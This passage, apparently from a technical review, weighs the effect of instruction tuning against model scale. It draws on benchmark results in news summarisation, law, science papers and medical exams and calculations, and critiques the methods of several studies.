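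Without exemplars, the base models often ignored the instruction. In one example, the 175B model mostly managed to summarise an article about a £140,000 handbag, although it wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world. Instead of stopping there, it added the irrelevant question "What is the main idea of the article?"

If a model's ratings vary between articles with a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is only a guess, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.11. The small tuned model's zero-shot lead of 0.76 would then be far too large to be due to chance. The large base model's five-shot lead of 0.27 would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is weaker but still fairly good evidence, especially as the other measures agree.

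A bigger problem is the quality of the exemplars. Zhang and colleagues used the datasets' own reference summaries, which came from website highlights and opening sentences. Raters scored these references below most of the models' summaries, and on XSUM they judged only 37% of them faithful. Giving five of them to the largest tuned model cut its faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77. The five-shot prompts may therefore have lowered the tuned models' scores, and better exemplars might have widened the gain from tuning. The loss was smaller on CNN/DM. Even with the better prompt for each model, the 175B base model's relevance rating there (4.34) is slightly above the tuned 350M model's (4.26), so the CNN/DM results give no evidence that tuning has a larger effect than a 500-fold increase in size.

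The comparison is also less controlled than it looks. Zhang and colleagues inferred the details of OpenAI's tuned models from their API names, and they warn that the actual training may have differed from what OpenAI published. The "350M" tuned model might not be a tuned version of the 350M base model. Zhang and colleagues also include reinforcement learning in their definition of instruction tuning, so the study can't separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of RLHF.

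Later accounts tend to omit the restriction to zero-shot prompts. Zhang and colleagues omit it in their own list of contributions, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as finding that instruction tuning had a greater impact than model size.

### Two model families with opposite results

Xu and colleagues tested how well 19 models of under 4 billion parameters summarised 2,000 news articles, and their own results are much less favourable to tuning. A quarter of the articles came from the BBC website in early 2024, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. All the prompts were zero-shot, because some models could take only 2,048 tokens of input. They scored each summary from 0 to 100 with BertScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to a reference summary. They used a second program to check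 whether the summary was factually consistent with the article.

Five of the base models had a tuned version in the test:

| Model | BertScore, base | BertScore, tuned | Consistent, base (%) | Consistent, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 68.9 | 68.4 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 71.4 | 71.4 | 96.5 | 92.5 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 67.8 | 67.9 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 60.2 | 72.2 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
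| Llama 3.2, 3B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

The two Llama models gained 10 to 12 points from tuning, and the other three hardly changed. Factual consistency fell in all five, though this may be partly because the tuned models copied less. Pegasus, an older model built for summarising, scored 99.9% on consistency because it often copied whole sentences.

Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 each appear at two sizes, the larger with roughly three times as many parameters, so both allow the four-model comparison. The tuned 1B Llama model beat the 3B base model by 7.9 points, so tuning had a larger average effect than scale. Scale had the larger average effect for Qwen2, where the tuned 0.5B model scored 3.0 points below the 1.5B base model.

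The reference summaries may have favoured tuned models, because two large tuned models wrote them. But a small check with human raters suggests that the Llama gain is real. Six people rated summaries of 20 articles for relevance from 1 to 5, and the 3B Llama model averaged 2.08 before tuning and 4.23 after. The 0.5B Qwen2 base model averaged 3.17, well above the Llama base model, which is six times its size.

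According to Xu and colleagues, the Llama base models included too much detail, and tuning led them to write more general summaries. Xu and colleagues do not settle why Qwen2 and InternLM2 did not benefit. The pre-training text of those two models may already have contained a lot of instruction data.

### Legal tasks

Studies in specialist fields outside medicine make a slightly different comparison, adding domain instructions to models that may or may not already have general instruction tuning. In law, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turned 58 legal datasets into about 12 million instruction examples for *LawInstruct*. They used T5, a Google base model, and Flan-T5, its instruction-tuned version, in four sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They tested the models on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks such as classifying contract clauses.

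These are the average LegalBench scores. "Base" in the column headings refers to a model's size, not to whether it is tuned.

| Starting model | Further tuning data | Small | Base | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | legal and general | 29.5 | 36.2 | 40.3 | 51.4 |
| Flan-T5 | none | 20.8 | 31.4 | 48.3 | 33.5 |
| Flan-T5 | legal only | 11.1 | 20.9 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Flan-T5 | general only | 32.8 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
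| Flan-T5 | legal and general | 31.5 | 44.1 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

With the same further tuning, models that started from Flan-T5 beat those that started from T5 at every size. The gap was 2.0 points at the smallest size, which was not statistically significant, then 7.9, 18.8 and 8.6 points as size increased. Going from the smallest size to the largest added more: 21.9 points for models that started from T5 and 28.5 for those that started from Flan-T5. But the XL model (about 3 billion parameters) that started from Flan-T5 beat the XXL model (about 11 billion) that started from T5 by 7.7 points. As with PaLM, prior instruction tuning could make up for a roughly fourfold difference in size but not for a very large one.

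The T5 models were also tuned on legal and general instructions before the test, so this is still not a comparison of tuned and untuned models. The gap shows the benefit of much more general tuning beforehand.

Niklaus and colleagues emphasise the gains from legal instructions, which they put at 16% for the XL model and 90.5% for the XXL model. The XXL gain is probably an artefact of a low baseline. They scored the original Flan-T5 XXL at 31.3 (33.5 when averaged slightly differently, as in the table), but the LegalBench team had published 60.1 for the same model. After legal tuning it scored 59.6, about the same as the published score for the original.

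The legal content also contributed little to the gains. For the XL model, further tuning on general instructions alone raised the score by 8.7 points, and adding legal instructions raised it by another 2.1. Averaged over the four model sizes, the mixture with legal instructions scored only about one point higher than general instructions alone. Tuning on legal instructions alone made three of the four models worse, possibly because the instructions were worded differently from the test.

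More legal text did not help much either. Before the instruction tuning, Niklaus and colleagues continued pre-training some models on a 689-gigabyte legal corpus. This raised the smallest model's score from 34.9 to 39.3 but slightly lowered the scores of the other three. They suggest that larger models may already retain more from their original pre-training. However, they also changed the type of training task and the input length between the two stages, which could have hidden a benefit.

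### Scientific papers

In science, domain instructions made a much larger difference. In *SciRIFF*, Wadden, Shi and colleagues (2024) assembled 137,000 examples from 54 tasks on understanding research papers, such as extracting the names of genes and diseases from an abstract or checking a claim against it. They kept nine tasks for testing and trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a base model from Meta. They trained some models on general instructions, producing Tülu V2, before any science instructions.

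| Training after pre-training | Science score, 7B | Science score, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 36.7 | 47.5 |
| Science instructions | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| Science and general together | 46.0 | 50.8 |
| General first, then science | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| General first, then both | 47.0 | 50.7 |

Training on science instructions instead of general ones raised the 7B model's score about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. The 7B model trained only on science instructions scored 48.0, and the 70B model trained only on general instructions scored 47.5. The advantage of science instructions over general ones shrank from 11.3 points at 7B to 3.6 at 70B. Wadden and colleagues suggest that larger models can more easily do complex tasks without specific training.

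Unlike in law, starting from a model with general tuning brought no clear benefit. When later training used only science instructions, models that started from Llama 2 outperformed those that started from a generally tuned model at both sizes, by 1.0 and 2.3 points. General tuning did help preserve other abilities. On general tests, models trained only on science instructions scored lower than models trained on general instructions, by roughly half at 7B and a third at 70B.

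Wadden and colleagues report no science score for untuned Llama 2, so their results don't show the total effect of tuning. They do show how much that effect depends on the tuning data. Of two tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat scored 19.5 on the science tasks and Tülu V2 7B scored 36.7. That 17.2-point gap is larger than the 10.8 points Tülu V2 gained from a tenfold increase in size.

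Much of that gap came from the form of the answers. Most SciRIFF tasks require structured, machine-readable answers, which Llama 2 Chat often failed to produce. It scored zero on finding biomedical terms in abstracts, while training on science instructions raised the 7B Tülu V2 model's score on that task from 15.1 to 55.7. On a biomedical question-answering task, though, the Tülu model's score fell from 44.5 to 37.5. The nine test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks and shared their style. This probably explains much of the contrast with law, where the training instructions and the test came from different collections and differed in wording on some tasks.

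### More pre-training text before the tuning

All these comparisons of scale vary the number of parameters. The amount of pre-training text is harder to study because few developers release versions of a model saved partway through training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of instruction tuning to each saved version of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters.

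Before tuning, more training text always improved the model's performance. But after tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on several reasoning and question-answering tests, which put it level with a model trained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In the terms of the four-model comparison, tuning changed the scale effect from positive to negative.

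Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more fragile, so that the same change to its weights destroys more of what it has learnt. To test this, they trained much smaller models on different amounts of text and added random noise to the weights. The same noise did more damage to the models trained on more text.

They also prove a version of the result for a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Let σ<sub>n</sub> be the strength of the *n*-th feature, *d* the number of dimensions, and γ² the variance of the noise later added to each weight. Learning the *n*-th feature changes the expected loss after the noise by at least

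$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n = 2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The term σ<sub>n</sub>² is the improvement from knowing the feature, and 2*d*γ²σ<sub>n</sub> is the extra damage that noise can do once the network relies on that feature. If 2*d*γ² is 1, a feature of strength 3 improves the loss by 9 and adds 3 in damage, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.5 improves the loss by only 0.25 and adds 0.5 in damage. Once only weak features are left to learn, further pre-training makes the network worse after noise is added, even though the network keeps improving before the noise.

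Instruction tuning differs from random noise, and Springer and colleagues point out a flaw in the evidence from OLMo-1B. The saved versions came from a single training run in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell over time. Later versions had therefore been trained on more text and at a lower rate. To avoid this problem, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately on each amount of text, lowering the rate to zero every time. Overtraining still appeared in several of these tests, though the models were far smaller than any that people use.

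The learning rate may nevertheless be a large part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the rate constant for most of pre-training and cut it near the end. The damage from later tuning rose suddenly at the point in pre-training where the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling rate, rather than the amount of text alone, drives overtraining, but acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is consistent with this conclusion, as it favours leaving out the reduction altogether.

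Rofin and colleagues also tuned four 1B models on the Anthropic-HH conversations, and all four then did worse on six general tests. Tuning in smaller steps reduced the decline. Wei and colleagues also found that tuning harmed small models, but the 8B PaLM model improved. Much of Flan-PaLM's tuning data gave it practice at answering exam questions, whereas conversations give little.

The overtraining result concerns an increase of about 30% in a very long training run, from 2,300 to 3,000 tokens per parameter, so it doesn't mean that pre-training text is unimportant. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. PaLM was trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, about 98 for the 8B model and 1.4 for the 540B model, so overtraining is very unlikely to explain why tuning helped the largest PaLM model less than the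 smallest.

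## Comparisons of released base models with their tuned versions

Many developers publish both a base model from the end of pre-training and a tuned version meant for everyday use. Researchers can study tuning in large, recent models by giving both versions the same test, without training anything themselves. However, the difference in scores reflects everything the developer did after pre-training, which may include supervised instruction tuning, RLHF, safety training and, in newer models, practice at long written reasoning. Developers seldom publish the versions in between, so outside researchers usually cannot tell which step caused a gain or a loss.

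In some of these comparisons, the base model scored higher than the tuned one. When the prompts contained exemplars, the released version of GPT-4 scored about 2 points lower on medical exams than its base version. In a 2026 study of clinical calculations, base models beat their tuned versions in most pairs, but much of that lead probably comes from how the study sampled and scored the answers.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

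Nori, King and colleagues (2023) obtained access to GPT-4-base, OpenAI's GPT-4 before RLHF, and compared it with the tuned model in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They reused the prompt wording of Singhal and colleagues, with either no exemplars or five drawn at random from the same dataset. They also used a setting that pushed the model to reply with only an option letter. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the comparison is useful because this setting made it unlikely that the base model would lose marks for adding unnecessary text or the tuned model for declining to answer.

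| Test | Base, 5-shot | Tuned, 5-shot | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (four options) | 86.1 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| MedQA (five options) | 82.3 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| MedMCQA | 73.7 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| PubMedQA | 77.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 75.2 |
| MMLU, six medical topics pooled | 89.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

Nori and colleagues reported a 3 to 5% advantage for the base model. They found similar results on official practice materials for the US licensing exam and on the Chinese and Taiwanese parts of MedQA. The tuned version scored higher only once, on the professional medicine questions from MMLU with five exemplars (93.8% versus 92.7%), and tied once.

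The five-shot gap on MedQA is 3.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gaps on MedMCQA and PubMedQA are only 1.3 and 1.1 standard errors. MedQA with four options, MedMCQA and the six MMLU topics together contain 6,545 questions, and tuning PaLM 540B produced a gain of 2.1 points on this pool. The tuned version of GPT-4 answered about 139 fewer of these questions correctly than the base version, a loss of 2.1 points with a standard error of 0.7. Without exemplars, the loss was 3.9 points. Exemplars therefore helped the tuned version more than the base version, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for news summaries.

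OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, most of them not medical. The average score hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but some individual scores changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT maths score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. On MKSAP, a set of self-assessment questions for doctors, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, similar to the drops that Nori and colleagues measured. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its way of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The loss was therefore measured only on multiple-choice questions, and the tuned version may still write better answers.

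GPT-4-base also scored 32.5 points higher on MedQA than GPT-3.5, an earlier tuned model, when both had five exemplars. GPT-4 reportedly had many more parameters and much more training data, so this gap is consistent with scale having a larger effect than tuning. It doesn't measure the effect of scale alone, because the two models surely differed in other ways too.

### Why tuning helped PaLM and not GPT-4

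The results are compatible because the two base models performed very differently before tuning. Tuning helped the largest PaLM model much less than the smallest. GPT-4-base scored 27 points above that largest base model on MedQA, so the benefit could plausibly have shrunk to nothing at its level. If so, any harm from later training would appear as a net loss.

The clearest case is PubMedQA, where PaLM's large gain probably came from learning how to use the three answer labels. GPT-4-base scored 80.4% with no exemplars, so it could evidently use the labels already, and tuning could do little to improve its handling of the format.

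The training also differed. Flan-PaLM's tuning gave it practice at exam-style questions, whereas OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-4 better at following instructions and to reduce biased or dangerous output, which has little to do with choosing among four diagnoses. Nori and colleagues suggest that tuning for safety and instruction-following reduced accuracy somewhat, and that better methods might reduce this loss. This is plausible, but they had only the first and last versions of the model, so they could not separate the effect of safety training from the rest.

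### Smaller models on medical exams

Smaller open models give a picture closer to PaLM's. For *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024), the team collected medical multiple-choice questions from sources including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, a Spanish exam and a set on eye disease. The prompts had one exemplar. These are the averages over the datasets, on which random guessing would score 27.7%:

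| Model | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 42.9 | 45.9 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 47.1 | 50.3 | 3.2 |
| MPT, 7B | 27.6 | 31.6 | 4.0 |
| Falcon, 7B | 34.7 | 31.8 | −2.9 |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that tuned models do better than their base versions, but this is true of only three of the four pairs. Falcon's multiple-choice score fell after tuning by almost as much as the other models' scores rose. On questions that called for a written answer, though, its score for similarity in meaning to an expert's answer rose from 54.1 to 62.4.

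The two sizes of LLaMA 2, each with a base and a tuned version, allow the four-model comparison. Tuning added 3.1 points on average and scale added 4.3, although the larger model had less than twice as many parameters. The interaction was 0.2 points, so the base and tuned models gained about equally from the increase in size.

Larger models still outperform smaller ones among current tuned models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on medical questions, and the smaller ones scored 8.7 points lower. The strongest models now exceed the human-expert baseline on MedQA. They could also reconstruct a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer options, which suggests they had seen the questions before, but they did just as well on questions they could not reconstruct.

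### Clinical calculations

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent case against tuning in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They tested eight pairs of base and tuned models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Three of their four tests were mathematical, and the fourth was MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical calculations.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 55 calculators that doctors commonly use. Each of its 1,047 questions gives a note about a patient and asks for one value. Thirty-six of the calculators use an equation, for example to estimate kidney function, and for most of these an answer within 5% of the true value counts as correct. The other 19 add up points under a set of rules, and the total must match exactly. For example, the HEART score, used for patients with chest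 pain, gives one point for an age of 45 to 64 and two for an age over 65. A model has to know the formula or rules, find the right numbers in the note and do the arithmetic.

GPT-4, the best model in that first study, scored 50.9% with a single attempt at each question. Meditron, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on medical text but not instruction-tuned, scored 0.4% when asked to reason step by step with no exemplar. With one exemplar, it scored 26.3%, close to the scores of two well-known general models. The exemplar was a worked solution for the same calculator, so it supplied the formula as well as the format.

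Munjal and colleagues scored their models by Pass@20, the share of questions for which at least one of 20 sampled answers is correct. These are their overall results on MedCalc-Bench, with step-by-step reasoning in both settings:

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, one-shot | Tuned, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.9 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 43.7 |
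| Llama3-3B | 62.1 | 28.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 60.2 | 79.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7 | 44.9 | 61.6 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 89.4 | 74.8 |

The base model outperformed its tuned version in six of eight pairs with no examples in the prompt, and in seven with one example. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning don't reliably carry over to a specialist domain. Taken at face value, the one-shot results contradict the claim that tuning is what makes a model useful with few examples.

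### Twenty different attempts against one attempt repeated

However, Munjal and colleagues generated the base and tuned models' attempts differently. For the base models, they used a method from Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024). It starts one answer from each of the most probable first tokens, then continues each answer with the most probable token at every step. Different openings can lead to quite different solutions. In Wang and Zhou's example, the model had to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. Its most likely answer was $60, which is wrong, but the answer that opened with "We can calculate" included the working and reached the correct total of $64.

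The tuned models instead produced 20 answers by random sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its likeliest token. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the original probability of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the model picks that token with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 0.05, the exponent is 20. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and all others are much less likely, the second becomes (0.4/0.5)²⁰ ≈ 0.01 times as likely as the first, so the model picks it about once in 90 tries. Most of the 20 answers from a tuned model will therefore be nearly the same.

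Khandekar and colleagues' results for single attempts support this. When asked to answer directly, without reasoning, Llama 3 70B got 20.8% right in one attempt. The tuned Llama model of that size in Munjal and colleagues' study got 21.8% right in 20 attempts. With one exemplar, the scores were 39.5% and 42.5%. The teams may have used slightly different versions of the model, but the extra 19 attempts seem to have added little to the scores.

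Giving only the base model the better method can change which version wins. Wang and Zhou tested it on both versions of Mistral-7B:

| Test | Base, ordinary | Base, varied openings | Tuned, ordinary | Tuned, varied openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Whether a celebrity's birth year is odd or even | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

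The tuned version scored higher in every comparison where both versions used the same method. If only the base version had used varied openings, it would have scored higher on two of the three tests. Wang and Zhou also chose one final answer from the set, based on the model's confidence in it, whereas Pass@20 gives credit if any answer in the set is correct. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling on tuned models and leave this for later work. They say they aimed to test whether a base model with a stronger sampling method could match a tuned one, which is a narrower question than whether tuning helps.

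### Questions that reward guessing

Pass@20 measures whether at least one of 20 attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, this will happen 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the time. The measure can be reasonable when the answers can be checked, as a computer can check a proof, but a doctor who needs a patient's risk score has no way to know which of 20 different numbers to use.

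The problem is worst for scores with few possible values. The PERC rule, which helps to rule out a blood clot in the lung, counts how many of eight criteria a patient meets, so the answer is a whole number from 0 to 8. Twenty random guesses would include the right answer about 91% of the time. The base version of the tiny Qwen3-0.6B model scored 93.3% without exemplars on the category that includes this rule. It scored 5.0% on questions that ask for a date, which are very hard to guess.

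Munjal and colleagues report results by category, so the one-shot scores can be split into equations (667 questions) and rules (380 questions).

| Model | Equations, base | Equations, tuned | Rules, base | Rules, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.2 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 48.7 |
| SmolLM-3B | 36.7 | 48.6 | 58.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama3-3B | 42.4 | 38.8 | 53.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 67.9 | 50.0 |
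| Qwen3-14B | 84.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.5 | 49.6 | 67.1 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 60.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 89.2 | 58.7 |

The base version led on rules in all eight pairs, by 11 to 37 points. On equations, which are much harder to guess, the tuned version led in five pairs, though by less than a point for DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the base models' overall lead therefore comes from questions where varied guesses help most. Guessing may not explain all of it, since Kimi-K2 and Llama3-70B also did better on equations before tuning, but those leads could still come from having 20 different attempts.

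Errors in MedCalc-Bench add to the problem. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 mistakes in the calculators' code. One misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score on an index of chronic illness. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) discarded 108 of 1,048 cases as faulty or out of date. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer all 20 times gets no credit, while one that gives 20 different answers may match the official one by chance.

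Krohn-Grimberghe also doubts that the test measures clinical reasoning. When the prompt included the calculator's formula, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range tuned model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% with one answer per question. Much of the difficulty was in remembering formulas that a doctor would look up.

### Repeated numbers and lost answers

Some of the scores in Munjal and colleagues' tables also look like reporting errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical zero-shot scores in six of the seven categories and differ by only two questions out of 240 in the seventh. Two unrelated models would almost never agree so closely. These two base models also have the largest zero-shot leads over their tuned versions, at 22.6 and 33.1 points. Without them, the base version leads in four of the remaining six pairs.

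Only the same two base models got worse with an exemplar, by 17.1 and 15.7 points. If their zero-shot scores are wrong, these drops may not be real. Qwen3-0.6B also has repeated scores, since its one-shot base scores match the zero-shot base scores of Qwen3-8B in every category. The other five base models gained 9 to 20 points from the exemplar. Seven of the eight tuned models also improved, by 4 to 27 points, while the tuned Llama3-70B fell by 2.4.

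Another table compares the base models with tuned versions that had to answer directly, without reasoning. The largest base model lead is 38 points, for Kimi-K2. But every base score is identical to the one for step-by-step reasoning, so the team seems to have used one set of base results for both comparisons. If so, the large gaps mostly reflect how much the tuned models lost when they could not reason first.

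The tuned models may also have scored lower because of how they had to format their answers. They had to reply in JSON, a structured format that a program can read, while a small language model extracted the answers from the base models' output. The GSM8K scores make such a problem likely. Without exemplars, the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 67% and 70%, while the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%. With eight exemplars, the four larger models scored between 95% and 98%. A model with a trillion parameters is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic than one with 0.6 billion, so something in the zero-shot set-up probably lowered the larger models' scores. Munjal and colleagues instead interpret the lower zero-shot scores as a sign that tuned models depend on exemplars to reason well.

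The study gives good evidence that base models can often produce a correct clinical calculation in at least one of 20 attempts, especially after seeing a worked example. Kimi-K2's base version did so for 89.5% of the equation questions, so it must have learned much of the necessary knowledge during pre-training. Finding out whether the base or tuned version is more useful in practice would require sampling both in the same way and scoring one answer per question.

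### Knowledge of population statistics

A test that did not involve sampling answers from the models mildly favoured tuning. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can accurately estimate how common things are in different parts of the US population, such as how likely a person of a given age, sex and income is to have diabetes. The correct figures come from large national surveys. The researchers took each model's estimate from the probabilities it assigned to the listed answers, or from the range of percentages to which it assigned the highest probability.

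They compared base and tuned versions on 94 tasks, of which 39 concerned diabetes, high blood pressure or depression. Each task has a score of the form

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0\right)$$

where *D* is the distance from the true probabilities, added up over the possible answers and averaged over the population. The baseline is whichever does better of two uninformed guesses: 50% for everyone, or whichever of 0% and 100% is closer to the overall rate. Suppose that 12% of a group has diabetes. Guessing 0% is off by 0.12 for "yes" and 0.12 for "no", a distance of 0.24. A model that estimates 15% has a distance of 0.06 and scores 75. One that estimates 25% has a distance of 0.26 and scores 0.

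In every model family with both versions available, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral, the tuned version's average equalled or beat the base version's. Tuning raised the score from zero on some tasks and, less often, lowered it on others. Plečko and colleagues describe this as no substantial change. The comparison leaves out Phi-4 because Microsoft withheld its base version over safety concerns.

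All the scores were poor, which limits what the comparison can show. The best open model averaged 33 out of 100 on these tasks with the more favourable type of question. On a subset of 63 tasks, answering with the national average for everyone would have scored 46. Because the scale stops at zero, two versions can tie on a task even when one is much less accurate. The prompts contained no examples, so the result is weak evidence about few-shot use. The result does make a general loss of medical knowledge from tuning less likely.

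### Base and tuned versions as starting points

In other recent comparisons, researchers trained both versions further on medical data before testing them. *CaReAQA* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about heart and lung recordings, gave the same training to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, its tuned version and three other tuned models. The base version generally matched or beat the others. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. After the same medical training, the base version averaged 52.8% on five medical tests, 14.7% better than the other version.

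Wadden and colleagues found a similar result for scientific papers. Someone with thousands of medical training examples may therefore do just as well starting from a base model. Someone with only a few examples to put in a prompt doesn't have that option and needs a model that can already use them.

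## Experiments that add medical text or medical instructions

A general model may do badly on a medical test because it lacks medical knowledge, or because it lacks practice at giving answers in the form the test requires. Continued pre-training addresses the lack of knowledge by training the model further to predict the next word in medical articles and notes. Medical instruction tuning addresses the lack of practice, and may add some knowledge too.

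In zero-shot tests, training on medical instructions usually brought much larger gains than training on medical text, mainly because untuned models gave few usable answers. When researchers first trained models with and without the extra medical text on a test's own format, the text added only about two percentage points on medical questions. The largest gains came on tasks that were also in the tuning data, so they are weak evidence about new tasks.

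### Me-LLaMA: medical text, then instructions

In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) continued pre-training the base versions of LLaMA 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on 129 billion tokens. The mix was 15 parts biomedical articles, one part clinical notes and four parts general text. They included the general text to keep the models from losing what they had already learned. They then tuned the models on 214,595 instruction samples, including patients' questions, medical flash cards, general conversations and tasks based on hospital notes.

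They tested the models on 12 datasets before and after each stage, with no exemplars. In the table, F1 penalises both missed and wrong answers, and ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. All scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | 13B, base | 13B, + text | 13B, + text and instructions | 70B, base | 70B, + text | 70B, + text and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
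| PubMedQA (accuracy) | 21.6 | 26.6 | 70.0 | 13.2 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| MedQA (accuracy) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.5 | 28.1 | 52.3 |
| MedMCQA (accuracy) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 44.9 | 1.2 | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| EmrQA, questions on patient records (F1) | 3.8 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| i2b2, finding problems, tests and treatments (F1) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| DDI, drug interactions (F1) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 3.4 | 11.8 | 28.3 |
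| HoC, cancer topics of an abstract (F1) | 25.3 | 21.0 | 33.5 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 54.4 |
| MTSample, specialty of a note (F1) | 4.2 | 7.2 | 22.9 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 38.4 |
| PubMed, article summaries (ROUGE-L) | 17.0 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, radiology summaries (ROUGE-L) | 5.1 | 17.2 | 40.0 | 5.9 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
| BioNLI, whether a biomedical statement follows (F1) | 10.9 | 6.0 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 43.6 |
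| MedNLI, the same for clinical notes (F1) | 17.2 | 20.6 | 47.2 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 67.5 |

The gains from each stage, in points, are:

| Dataset | Text, 13B | Instructions, 13B | Text, 70B | Instructions, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 5.0 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 8.6 |
| MedQA | 0.0 | 42.7 | 27.6 | 24.2 |
| MedMCQA | 0.0 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 9.2 |
| EmrQA | 8.4 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| i2b2 | 2.2 | 23.3 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
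| DDI | 0.1 | 17.8 | 8.4 | 16.5 |
| HoC | −4.3 | 12.5 | −0.3 | 29.2 |
| MTSample | 3.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| PubMed | −0.2 | −5.2 | −4.8 | 5.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 12.1 | 22.8 | 7.8 | 28.1 |
| BioNLI | −4.9 | 13.5 | 21.4 | −6.3 |
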